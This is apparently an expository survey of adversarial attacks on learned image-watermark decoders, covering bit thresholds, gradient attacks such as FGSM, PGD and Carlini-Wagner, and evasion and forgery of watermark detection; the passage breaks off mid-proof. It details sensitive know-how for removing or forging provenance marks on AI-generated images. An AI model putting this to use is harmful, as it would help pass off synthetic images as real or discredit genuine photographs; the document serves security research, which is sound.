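# Adversarial examples against learned image decoders

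## What a learned image decoder reads and what an adversarial perturbation is

A learned image decoder is a neural network that reads a hidden message, a short string of bits, from an image. A second network, the encoder, has written those bits into the pixels too faintly for a viewer to notice. The usual purpose is watermarking. A company marks the pictures that its image generator produces, and whoever holds the decoder can later check a picture for the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its own system.

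Learned image decoders, like other neural networks that process images, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small to see but make the output wrong. Someone who can compute how the output depends on each pixel can search for such a change. Researchers first studied these perturbations on classifiers, which assign an image to one class from a list. A decoder outputs many bits at once, and a rule then compares them with a known message, so what counts as a wrong output depends on how the bits are produced and how the rule counts them.

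### From pixels to bits

The encoder takes an image and a message of n bits and returns an image that looks the same. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's scheme, in which the encoder computes a faint pattern w from the image x and the message. The marked image is x + α·w, where α sets the strength of the mark. The decoder receives only the marked image, often after somebody has cropped or compressed it.

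Most current decoders have the same build, which Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, take apart. A convolutional network, whose small filters slide across the picture, computes features at every position. A pooling step condenses these into one vector, and a linear layer turns the vector into n real numbers, one per bit. These numbers are the logits. A positive logit gives a 1 and a negative logit a 0, so the logits 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and −3.0 become the bits 1010. (Some schemes put out values between 0 and 1 and cut at 0.5, which comes to the same thing.)

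Rounding a logit to a bit discards its distance from zero. The logits 0.3 and 2.1 both count as a 1, but a small change turns only the first into a 0. Gesny and Giboulot measured this margin on 10,000 marked images for three published schemes. The logits for a given bit value roughly followed a bell curve, centred about three standard deviations from zero for Pixel Seal and for Adobe's TrustMark, and about two for VideoSeal, an earlier Meta scheme. With a bell curve centred two standard deviations from zero, about 2 bits in 100 would come out wrong even if nobody had altered the image.

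Bit accuracy is the share of decoded bits that match the embedded message. The decoder has no output that means "no message", so it also returns n bits for an unmarked image, and about half of them match by chance.

### How the two networks learn

The encoder learns the hidden pattern through training. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained the encoder and decoder together, and later schemes still use this method. In each training step, the encoder hides a random message in a photograph, a "noise layer" distorts the result, and the decoder tries to recover the message. The training then adjusts both networks to reduce a weighted sum of penalties: one for the difference between the sent and decoded messages, one for the difference between the original and marked images, and a small one for the success of a third network that tries to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The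 message and image penalties conflict because a more visible mark makes the message easier to recover but changes the image more.

The noise layer makes the mark survive ordinary handling. Zhu and colleagues hid 30 bits in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels and compared networks trained with and without distortions such as blurring, cropping and JPEG compression. Under JPEG compression, bit accuracy rose from 50%, no better than chance, when training included no distortions to 85% when the noise layer simulated compression.

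The compression had to be simulated because training relies on gradients, and JPEG rounds its frequency coefficients, a step that has no useful gradient. Zhu and colleagues used stand-ins that delete mostly high-frequency coefficients. Pixel Seal applies the real operation in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it changed nothing. *StegaStamp* (Tancik and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to much harsher distortions. It simulated printing and re-photographing between the two networks and recovered 95% of 100 bits in real-world conditions.

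All this gives robustness on average, over distortions that the designer listed beforehand. Gowal and colleagues treat everyday robustness and security against an attacker as different optimisation problems. Everyday robustness requires a low average error over random transformations, while security requires a low error under the worst transformation the attacker can find. They call training for the second case largely unsolved. Some watermarking papers obscure this difference by using "adversarial training" to mean training on blur and compression. In the machine-learning literature, the phrase means training on perturbations optimised against the network itself.

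### Marks added after generation and marks made during it

HiDDeN, Pixel Seal and SynthID-Image add a watermark to a finished image, which is called post-hoc watermarking. Gowal and colleagues chose this approach for SynthID-Image because one scheme can serve all of Google's current and future generators. But anyone who runs an openly released generator can skip the watermarking step.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, closed that gap by building the mark into the generator. A latent diffusion model first produces a compressed representation of a picture, and a final network expands it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues trained a message decoder with the HiDDeN recipe, discarded its encoder, and then briefly retrained that final network until every picture it produced carried one fixed message. Rebuffi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark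 in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, take an intermediate approach. They train a post-hoc scheme on the compressed representation and can then distil it into the generator.

Where the mark came from matters little for an attack on the decoder. Stable Signature still relies on a trained network to read its message, and this network is as exposed to attack as the one in HiDDeN. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang et al., 2024) also embeds a string of bits, but its detector has to run the generator's diffusion process in reverse to recover them.

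### How many bits must match

Reading a message and detecting a mark are separate tasks. A provider who gives each customer a different message has to read it, ideally with every bit right. A provider who only wants to know whether a picture came from its own generator can embed the same message everywhere, count how many decoded bits agree with it, and compare that count to a threshold. The decoder and the threshold together form a detector. Other detectors work differently. SynthID-Image has a separate output for detection, and *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) measures the angle between the message and the vector of logits, without rounding the logits to bits.

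The threshold follows from what happens on unmarked images. Suppose that each decoded bit of such an image agrees with the message with probability one half, independently of the other bits. The number of matches M then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of at least t matches among n bits is

P(M ≥ t) = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. This is the false-positive rate of a detector that flags every image with t or more matches. The provider decides which rate is tolerable and takes the smallest t that achieves it.

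For 256 bits and a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, the detector needs at least 159 matching bits, a bit accuracy of 0.621. If each bit matches by chance with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the number of matches has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8. The probability of 159 or more matches is then 0.64 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 158 would raise the rate to 1.07 in 10,000, just over the limit.

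Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, use the same binomial sum but give a threshold of about 0.613 for this case. That threshold corresponds to 157 matches and a false-positive rate of 1.74 in 10,000, so it is slightly too lenient. They also define a two-sided detector, which flags an image if unusually many or unusually few of its bits match the message. Counting both tails doubles the sum, which raises the requirement to at least 160 matches or, at the other end, at most 96.

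Longer messages tolerate a larger share of errors. For a false-match rate of one in a million, the 48-bit messages of Stable Signature need 41 matching bits, or 85%, while 256-bit messages need 167, or 65%. A provider that compares an image with the messages of 1,000 customers has 1,000 chances of a false match, so Fernandez and colleagues raise their threshold from 41 to 44.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) sets the threshold differently. Its experiments use Pixel Seal's 256 bits with a threshold of 0.75, halfway between chance and perfect recovery. Under the coin-toss model, this gives a false-positive rate below one in 10¹⁵. Such a high threshold protects owners of unmarked images, but it also classifies an image with 180 matching bits as unmarked, although chance would almost never produce that many matches. Attack success rates can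 therefore be compared only between experiments that use comparable thresholds.

A decoder's bits on unmarked images probably don't behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits on such images were correlated and strongly biased towards certain values. Measurements in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) show bias, correlation or both in the official decoders of Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal.

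Jiang and colleagues answer this by pointing out that if the provider draws the message at random, every bit of any given image matches it with probability one half, however lopsided the decoder. This makes the formula correct as an average over messages, but a provider draws one message and applies it to millions of images, and the false positive rate for that message can differ from the average. For example, suppose a decoder's 256 output bits always come in 128 identical pairs, with each pair a fair coin. If the two message bits in every pair also agree, about 3 unmarked images in 1,000 reach 159 matches, some thirty times the intended limit of 1 in 10,000. If they disagree in every pair, each unmarked image has exactly 128 matches and a false positive cannot happen.

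One repair is whitening, a linear transformation that removes the bias and correlation from the logits. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* reports that, after whitening, the predicted and measured false-positive rates agree on two sets of a million images. The other repair, used by Gowal and colleagues, is to drop the coin-flip model and calibrate the detector on a held-out set of unmarked images, counting how many score at least as high as the image being tested. This method doesn't assume that the bits behave like coin flips, but it requires at least 9,999 unmarked images to support a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

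### Measuring the size of a change

Watermarks and attacks both have to stay inconspicuous, and researchers measure both with the same yardsticks. Let the pixel values run from 0 to 1. The mean squared error between two images is the average of the squared differences over all values, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error)

in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference.

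Attack papers usually limit a perturbation by one of two norms, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so for an image of fixed size it carries the same information as the PSNR.

If every value in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels changes by 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 2/255, or about 0.008, its ℓ2 norm is about 3.5, and the PSNR is 42.1 decibels. If only one value in a hundred changes, but by 20 steps, the ℓ2 norm and the PSNR stay the same, while the ℓ∞ norm is ten times larger. Gesny and Giboulot fix the watermarks themselves at 42 decibels when they compare schemes. We can't determine from these numbers whether a person would notice the change, because an error in a clear sky is easier to see than an equal one in foliage.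 Gowal and colleagues rely on human raters for the final judgement.

### The adversarial example, and who would make one

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by optimisation, to make a network give a wrong output. Given an image x and a network D, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes D(x + δ) wrong in the desired way, typically by following the network's gradients. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade trained classifiers. In a paper first circulated the same year, Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to images can make deep classifiers mislabel them, and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

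Learned watermarking grew directly out of the discovery of adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if an invisible change to an image can control a network's output, it can also carry information. The pattern an encoder adds is, in effect, a perturbation that the decoder has been trained to map to a chosen output. An attacker exploits the same sensitivity with a perturbation the decoder was not trained on.

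The attacker's goal determines how many decoded bits the attack must control. In evasion, a marked image has to pass as unmarked. With 256 bits and a one-sided threshold of 159 matches, an image that decodes perfectly must lose at least 98 matches. In forgery, an unmarked image has to pass as marked, for instance to discredit a genuine photograph as machine-made. Such an image starts with about 128 matches by chance, so the attacker needs about 31 more. An attacker may instead want to change the message so that a marked picture points to a different customer. Every bit must then match the new message, except the few that an error-correcting code would repair.

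The other half of a threat model is the attacker's access to the decoder. With white-box access, the attacker has the decoder's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker can get the weights without a break-in if the provider publishes the decoder so that anyone can check images, or ships it inside an app that someone reverse-engineers. With query access, the attacker submits images and sees only the detector's answers, as with an online checking service. An attacker with neither must work without feedback from the decoder, or train a surrogate decoder and hope that images that fool it also fool the real one.

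An attacker with access to the decoder may still lack other information. In the white-box setting of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker doesn't have the encoder, the provider's message or the threshold. The message is more useful to a forger than to an evader. Having the same picture with and without its mark also gives an attacker an advantage, which the three levels of access don't cover. Some schemes also use a secret key, which the attacker may or may not know. Gesny and Giboulot treat protecting the key as a separate problem from the decoder's resistance to perturbations.

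## How gradients are used to optimise a perturbation

An attacker with white-box access can compute how strongly every output of the decoder responds to every pixel value. This turns the search for an adversarial perturbation into an ordinary optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss L, a single number that rises as the decoder's output moves away from the correct one, and tries to

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

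where x is the image, δ the change and ε the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. Training a network uses the same machinery, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, while an attack adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone.

The attacker chooses the direction of the search using the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of L with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward sweep. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, it computes all 49,152 derivatives with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary decodings. An attacker with only query access has to estimate the gradient from the detector's outputs, which takes far more computation.

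### Why the loss uses logits

The number of wrong bits is unsuitable as a loss because it has no useful gradient. If a tiny change to one pixel lowers a logit from 0.300 to 0.299, the bit is still a 1 and the number of wrong bits stays the same. The step that rounds logits to bits has a derivative of zero everywhere except at a logit of exactly zero, where the derivative is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so the gradient with respect to the image is also zero, and an optimiser that follows it leaves the perturbation unchanged. Bit accuracy and the detector's final decision have the same problem because both depend on the rounded bits.

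A decoder's logits change when the pixels change, so attackers compute the loss on the logits and use the decoded bits only to check for success. In *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) do this with their own decoder when they optimise an image until it carries a chosen message. Their loss compares the decoder's real-valued outputs with the message, and they round the outputs only to decide when to stop.

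The gradient of a loss can also become very small without any rounding. Many losses first map the logit z to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)). That slope is 0.24 at a logit of 0.3, 0.045 at a logit of 3 and 0.00005 at a logit of 10. When a decoder predicts a bit with high confidence, the gradient after the sigmoid is therefore close to zero, although the logit itself may be just as sensitive to the pixels as before.

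### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately a linear function of the pixels:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g₁ to g_d are the entries of the gradient and d is the number of pixel values. Suppose the budget is an ℓ∞ budget, so that each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Each term of the sum contains only its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The best choice is always the full ε, with the same sign as the derivative:

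δ = ε · sign(g)

Changing each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and called it the fast gradient sign method. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step has length ε and follows the gradient itself, so pixels with larger derivatives change more.

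The method needs one gradient and one addition. For a linear model, the expansion is exact and no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a logistic regression classifier, which is linear, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is very large for a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them after the perturbation.

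### A linear example

Imagine a decoder in which one logit is simply a weighted sum of the 49,152 pixel values, with every weight equal to either 0.001 or −0.001. Let the budget be 2/255, so that no value moves by more than 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker wants to lower the logit, so each pixel with a positive weight goes down by 2 steps and each pixel with a negative weight goes up by 2. All the contributions have the same sign, and the logit falls by

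49,152 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.385

Now let the same changes have random signs, as if somebody had tossed a coin for each pixel. The contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

√49,152 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0017

The optimised and noisy images are equally far from the original in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so they have the same PSNR. But the optimised change moves the logit about 222 times (the square root of 49,152) as far as the noise typically does. The optimised change would flip a logit of 0.3, while noise would flip it only if its effect were more than 170 standard deviations from the mean. Neither would flip a logit of 2.1, which would require the attacker to change each pixel value by about 11 steps.

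In general, this ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so it depends on how the weights are distributed but not on their overall size. It reaches √d only when all the weights have the same magnitude. Weights that follow a bell curve around zero give about 177 for this image, and a decoder that read 100 of the pixel values with equal weight would give 10. An invisible watermark usually has to spread its signal over many pixels, so the large ratios are probably the relevant ones.

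A decoder can withstand random noise and still fail on optimised perturbations. Training on noisy images teaches the network to cope with changes whose effects nearly cancel out and so hardly move the logit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that misread 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. They trained the same kind of network with random noise of the same maximum size, once by adding or subtracting the maximum at each pixel and once by drawing each pixel's change uniformly from the allowed range. This made almost no difference, with error rates on optimised images of 86.2% and 90.4% respectively.

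"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares the linear effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, however faint that signal is compared with the rest of the picture. A watermark decoder is designed to respond this way.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Real decoders aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the image moves. A single large step follows directions that were right at the start and may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update in this form:

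x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

The attacker starts from the image, often after adding a little random noise. At every step, each pixel value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the image back inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of its original. For an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. With a single step of size ε from the original image, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

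Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 2 and a step of 1. Three steps upwards would take it to 103, but the projection keeps it at 102. The other pixels have also moved by then, so the derivative for this pixel may have changed sign. If it has, the next step takes the value back to 101, a correction that the single-step method can't make.

Following a gradient uphill leads to a local maximum, which could be much worse for the attacker than the best perturbation in the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, in directions from the original image that were nearly at right angles to each other, but the final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured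 that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so they used this one to produce the images for min-max training, in which a network learns from worst-case perturbations. Their experiments can't exclude a rare, much higher maximum that gradient searches miss, and they don't establish that a watermark decoder's loss has the same shape.

### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent maximises the damage within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. An attacker can instead search for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of damage. That problem is harder because the images that produce a wrong output do not form a simple box or ball onto which one can project an image.

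Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition with a penalty. For an attack measured in the ℓ2 norm, they solve

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. The constant c sets how much extra distortion the attacker accepts for progress towards a wrong output. If c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and fails. If c is too large, it succeeds but is bigger than it needs to be. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still succeeds, and run the whole optimisation again for each candidate value. They keep the pixel values valid by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w.

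They compared seven versions of f on a digit classifier, with randomly chosen target classes. One of the best versions subtracts the target class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. It succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 3.47. The same gap computed on probabilities, after the softmax that classifiers use in place of a sigmoid, succeeded on only 44% of the images. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, succeeded on every image but needed an average distortion of 4.35.

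The flattening described above explains the difference. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. The target logit changed almost linearly along the path between the two images, so one value of c could work throughout. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a similar effect on classifiers of small photographs. The attack succeeded on every image when it used logits, but with softmax outputs or cross-entropy its success rate fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on another. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient are less affected, because the size of the derivative doesn't matter unless it is so small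 that the computer stores it as zero.

The search for c makes the attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best constant ranged from about 0.0005 to 32 across digit images. Their method doesn't use this constant. At each step, it moves the perturbation along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and then rescales the perturbation to lie on a sphere around the original image. The sphere shrinks by a small percentage if the current image fools the network and grows by the same percentage if it doesn't. The perturbed image ends up moving back and forth across the boundary between right and wrong outputs while the perturbation slowly shrinks. For 1,000 photographs, the method took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack,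 and it achieved better results when any wrong class counted as a success.

The rule for resizing the sphere requires only a yes-or-no result, so it could use a detector's threshold directly, even though the threshold has no gradient. The direction would still have to come from the gradient of the logits.

The size of the perturbation that any attack finds is only an upper bound on how much change the network can withstand, because a better search may find a smaller perturbation. For example, defensive distillation, a way of retraining classifiers, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

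### JPEG compression, rounding and randomness

An attacker's image usually goes through other processing before it reaches the decoder. A website may compress it, or the detector may resize or filter it. Some of these steps have no useful gradient, just like the rounding of logits to bits. Attackers can treat such a step as the identity when they compute gradients, as Pixel Seal does with JPEG in training.

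Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a network f receives an image only after a processing step p, and p(x) looks much like x. The attacker computes p(x) exactly, runs the network on the result, and uses the gradient of f at p(x) as if it were the gradient at x. Each update is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more updates, but the errors average out enough for it to succeed. If p changes the image substantially, the attacker replaces p in the backward pass with a smooth function that resembles it. The forward pass still has to use p itself. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working.

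The attack was tested on classifiers that preprocess each image to try to remove adversarial perturbations. The defences included JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels, and for both, the identity function was a good enough substitute for the preprocessing step in the backward pass. Against the strongest defence, at the smallest perturbation budget its designers had considered, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on every image.

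Random processing calls for another method. A perturbation that fits one particular crop or rotation may fail on the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimise the average over all the transformations that might occur:

maximise the average of L(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t

To make a perturbation work under many transformations, an attacker can optimise its average loss over them. The gradient of that average is the average of the individual gradients, so at every step the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes a gradient through each and follows their mean. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" calls this method expectation over transformation and applies it to 1,000 photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each. Each result was tested under 1,000 new random combinations of scaling, rotation,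 shifting, brightness change and noise, and the classifier returned the chosen class in 96.4% of the trials on average. A 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface pattern was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints.

A perturbation generally has to be larger, and therefore more visible, to survive a wider range of transformations. For example, surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together requires a larger perturbation than surviving rotation alone.

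The same averaging also works against randomness in the network's processing. One defence resized each image at random and padded it at a random position before classifying it. Its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and in their strongest test the classifier's accuracy was 32.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices.

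Finally, saving the image rounds each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. This hardly affects large perturbations, but it can undo a very small one. Carlini and Wagner optimise over continuous values, round the result and, if the attack no longer works, adjust individual pixels one step at a time until it does. This repair never failed in their experiments.

### Why small changes have such large effects

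An attacker can use all these methods without knowing why networks are so sensitive, but the cause matters to a designer because it determines whether a better decoder could avoid the problem.

A watermark added to a finished picture is itself an invisible change, so subtracting it removes the mark just as invisibly. This doesn't explain why a change that is much smaller than the watermark, or quite unlike it, can also defeat the decoder. The theories that address this come almost entirely from research on classifiers.

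Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first influential explanation of adversarial examples. Networks consist largely of linear operations and functions that are linear over wide ranges, partly because such networks are easier to train. If this makes the whole network nearly linear around a given image, thousands of tiny changes to the image add up to a large change in the output, as in the linear example. The success of the one-step method and the almost straight path that Carlini and Wagner measured for the logits both support this explanation. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

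Li and colleagues applied the idea to watermark decoders by training versions of HiDDeN with decoders of different depths. They added random noise to one set of pixels during training, then tested the decoders with noise on the remaining pixels as well. Deeper decoders made fewer errors under the familiar noise and more under the unfamiliar noise. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to errors that grow as they pass through more linear layers, but the deeper networks may simply have fitted the training noise more closely. The test also used random noise, which has little effect on a linear model, so it is weak evidence about optimised perturbations.

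Measurements have counted against the strict form of the linear explanation. A network built from piecewise linear functions divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed these regions along straight lines from an image. The original image and the version altered by the fast gradient sign method lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall if their slopes are similar. Mądry and colleagues found a more serious problem. Some of their successful perturbations pointed against the initial gradient, and the agreement with that gradient weakened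 as the perturbation budget grew. Local linearity still explains well why a single gradient step so often works, but it can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it helps predict the class. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see and that a small perturbation can reverse. On this account, an adversarial perturbation replaces the fragile evidence for one class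 with real evidence for another. Different networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features, which would explain why perturbations transfer between them.

Their best evidence is an experiment with labels that look wrong. They gave each photograph in a training set a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output a different class, then changed the label to that class. A picture that looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still accurately classified normal, correctly labelled test photographs. It must have learned from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

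The experiment shows that fragile features can cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and it disputes that they are this useful. The theory remains the usual starting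 point for newer work.

A third explanation relies on geometry and doesn't require linear networks or special features. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely rare. Suppose images were random points with 49,152 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and a network made errors on 1% of them. A typical point would lie about 222 units from the centre. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all points would lie within 2.33 units of an error, or about 1% of that distance, whatever the shape of the error region. Any network that made occasional errors on such random inputs would therefore be easy to fool on most of them.

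The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, however, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space. Ilyas and colleagues object that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice. In another experiment, they rebuilt a set of training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network could help with the task. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and perturbed test images. The images had as many dimensions as before, so the number of dimensions alone can't have made the usual networks fragile. The geometric argument is better understood as a limit on how robust an imperfect network could be under idealised conditions.

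*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one also slightly activates others. On normal images, only a few features are active at once and this interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features a little so that their side effects add up on one target, much as the pixels' effects did in the linear example.

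Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the share of perturbations that transfer between toy networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. It also concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

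The explanations may partly describe the same thing. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. The paper supports this with a synthetic dataset in which the experimenters chose the fragile features in advance. It still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

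## From changing a class label to changing a hidden message

An attack on a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the right one. A watermark decoder outputs n bits, and one wrong bit rarely changes whether the watermark is detected. With 256 bits and a detection threshold of 159 matches, an evader has to push at least 98 logits across zero with a single perturbation.

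The changes to these logits share one perturbation budget. Suppose a linear decoder has 256 logits whose weight vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. The smallest ℓ2 change that moves k of the logits by a given amount is then √k times the smallest change that moves one. Flipping 98 equally confident bits takes a perturbation about 10 times as large as flipping one, and flipping all 256 takes one 16 times as large. In practice some bits have logits near zero, and an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can flip those with a smaller perturbation.

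Pushing an image further past a classifier's boundary only makes the misclassification more secure, but an attack on a decoder can get too many bits wrong. If every bit is wrong, the decoder returns the exact opposite of the message, which anyone who knows the message can recognise. To evade detection, an attacker therefore has to aim for about half the bits wrong, as with an unmarked image, whereas the usual objective of maximising the loss pushes towards getting them all wrong.

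### Flipping every bit

Jiang and colleagues start with the direct extension of adversarial examples. The attacker runs the decoder D on a marked image x, notes the decoded bits and looks for the smallest perturbation that reverses all of them:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to D(x + δ) = ¬D(x)

where ¬ reverses each bit. The attacker doesn't need the provider's message for this, only the decoder's own reading of the image. The search uses projected gradient descent on the distance between the decoder's real-valued outputs and the reversed bits.

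A successful search always evades a one-sided detector. Let b be the bit accuracy of the marked image and τ the threshold, which is above 0.5. The detector flagged the image before the attack, so b is greater than τ. Reversing every bit swaps matches and mismatches, so the new bit accuracy is 1 − b, which is less than 1 − τ and therefore less than τ. For example, an image with 240 matches out of 256 ends up with 16.

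An unmarked image would almost never have as few as 16 matches, so a detector can also flag bit accuracies below 1 − τ. This two-sided detector catches every image from this attack, because 1 − b is always below 1 − τ. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the attack always evaded the one-sided detector but never the two-sided one. In the 256-bit example, adding the second tail raises the required number of matches only from 159 to 160.

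However, the two-sided detector catches only attacks that go too far. If the search runs out of budget when 120 of the 256 bits still match, it has missed its target, but neither detector flags the image.

### Aiming at a random message

To stop halfway on purpose, the attacker has to know which bits match, but the provider's message is secret. The attacker could use the decoded bits instead and set the optimiser to flip any half of them. This can fail if the decoder misread the marked image. Suppose 32 of 256 decoded bits were already wrong. Their logits are probably close to zero, so the optimiser may well include all 32 among the 128 bits it flips. Those 32 bits become right and 96 others become wrong, which leaves 224 − 96 + 32 = 160 matches, just enough for the two-sided detector to flag the image.

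Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a target message t at random, with a fair coin toss for each bit, and steering the decoder towards it:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to BA(D(x + δ), t) ≥ 1 − η

BA is the bit accuracy between two messages, and the tolerance η is the small share of bits that may differ from the target. The proof that this works without the true message has four steps.

1. Fix the provider's message, whatever it is. Each bit of t agrees with it with probability one half, independently of the others, because the attacker tossed a fair coin. The number of agreements T therefore follows the same binomial distribution as the matches of an unmarked image in the coin-toss model.
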